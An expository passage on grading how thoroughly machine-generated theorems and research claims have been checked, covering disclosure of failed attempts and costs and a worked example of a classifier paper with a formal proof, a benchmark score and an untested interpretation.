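Kallel and El Louadi place OpenAI's August results at the second level. The levels describe how carefully people have examined a theorem, so even a trivial one could reach the fourth. An archive could reasonably list results at the first two levels without promising that an expert will review them. For results at the third level, a journal could skip line-by-line refereeing of the formal proof and consider only whether the result matters. To make the third level common, Kallel and El Louadi want journals to name and credit the statement auditor, and to pay them where possible.

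They also list what anyone announcing machine-generated discoveries should report:

- how many problems they attempted and how many they abandoned
- how they selected the problems
- what they spent on computing, including failed attempts
- how many hours people spent on formalization and on reviewing statements
- who reviewed the statements, and with what qualifications
- which definitions are local instead of coming from a library that experts have examined

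The first item is especially important. Suppose a laboratory attempts 1,000 problems and solves 10. If 0.5% of the other 990 attempts end with a valid proof of a subtly wrong statement, the laboratory will have about five false successes, and about a third of the results it announces will be wrong. A laboratory that solved 10 problems out of 20 would expect almost no false successes. Readers who see only the announced results can't tell these laboratories apart.

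The number of attempts is also needed to calculate the cost of each real solution. At $2,000 per attempt, the first laboratory spent $200,000 per solution and the second spent $4,000. A laboratory could still understate its failures, so a funder might require it to register a list of problems before it starts.

### A submission with three kinds of claim

Suppose a journal receives a paper about a new way to train image classifiers. It has a theorem that training always settles on a solution under certain conditions, a benchmark score that rises from 81% to 84%, and an interpretation that the method works because it ignores mislabelled images.

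The theorem comes with Lean code and a separate statement file, so it starts at the second level. An expert spends eight hours on the file and finds that the code covers only one-layer networks, although the paper's claim is about "neural networks". The authors narrow the claim and the expert signs the audit, which moves the theorem to the third level. If the authors add an appendix explaining how each definition matches the text, it can reach the fourth.

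These levels don't fit the benchmark result, but Zong and Zhang propose a broader scale that runs from 0 (a note that a paper is relevant) to 7 (successful use by others). Running the released code and getting 84% puts the result at level 4. Level 5 requires a reproduction, and level 6 requires new, independent evidence.

The authors disclose that they tried 40 variants on the same 1,000 test images and reported the best, so luck could explain most of the gain. The editor should ask for a score on new images before spending money on more training runs with the old test set.

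Only a referee has checked the interpretation, by reading it. The referee notices that the new method also trains for longer, which could explain the gain. The authors can test this by training the old method for just as long, and they can test their own interpretation by adding wrong labels on purpose. Until they do, the journal should print the interpretation as a conjecture.

If this paper carried a single "verified" badge, many readers would trust its interpretation because a kernel had checked the theorem. The journal should instead label each claim separately. Zong and Zhang suggest the label "no qualified evaluation recorded" for claims that no one has examined.

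They also propose a score for deciding which check to do next. The score rises with the claim's importance, its uncertainty and how much the check would add, and falls with the resources the check is expected to need. Here, testing the finished classifier on new images comes first, because it needs few resources and could overturn the paper's main practical claim. If the gain disappears, there is no need to run the experiments that would explain it.
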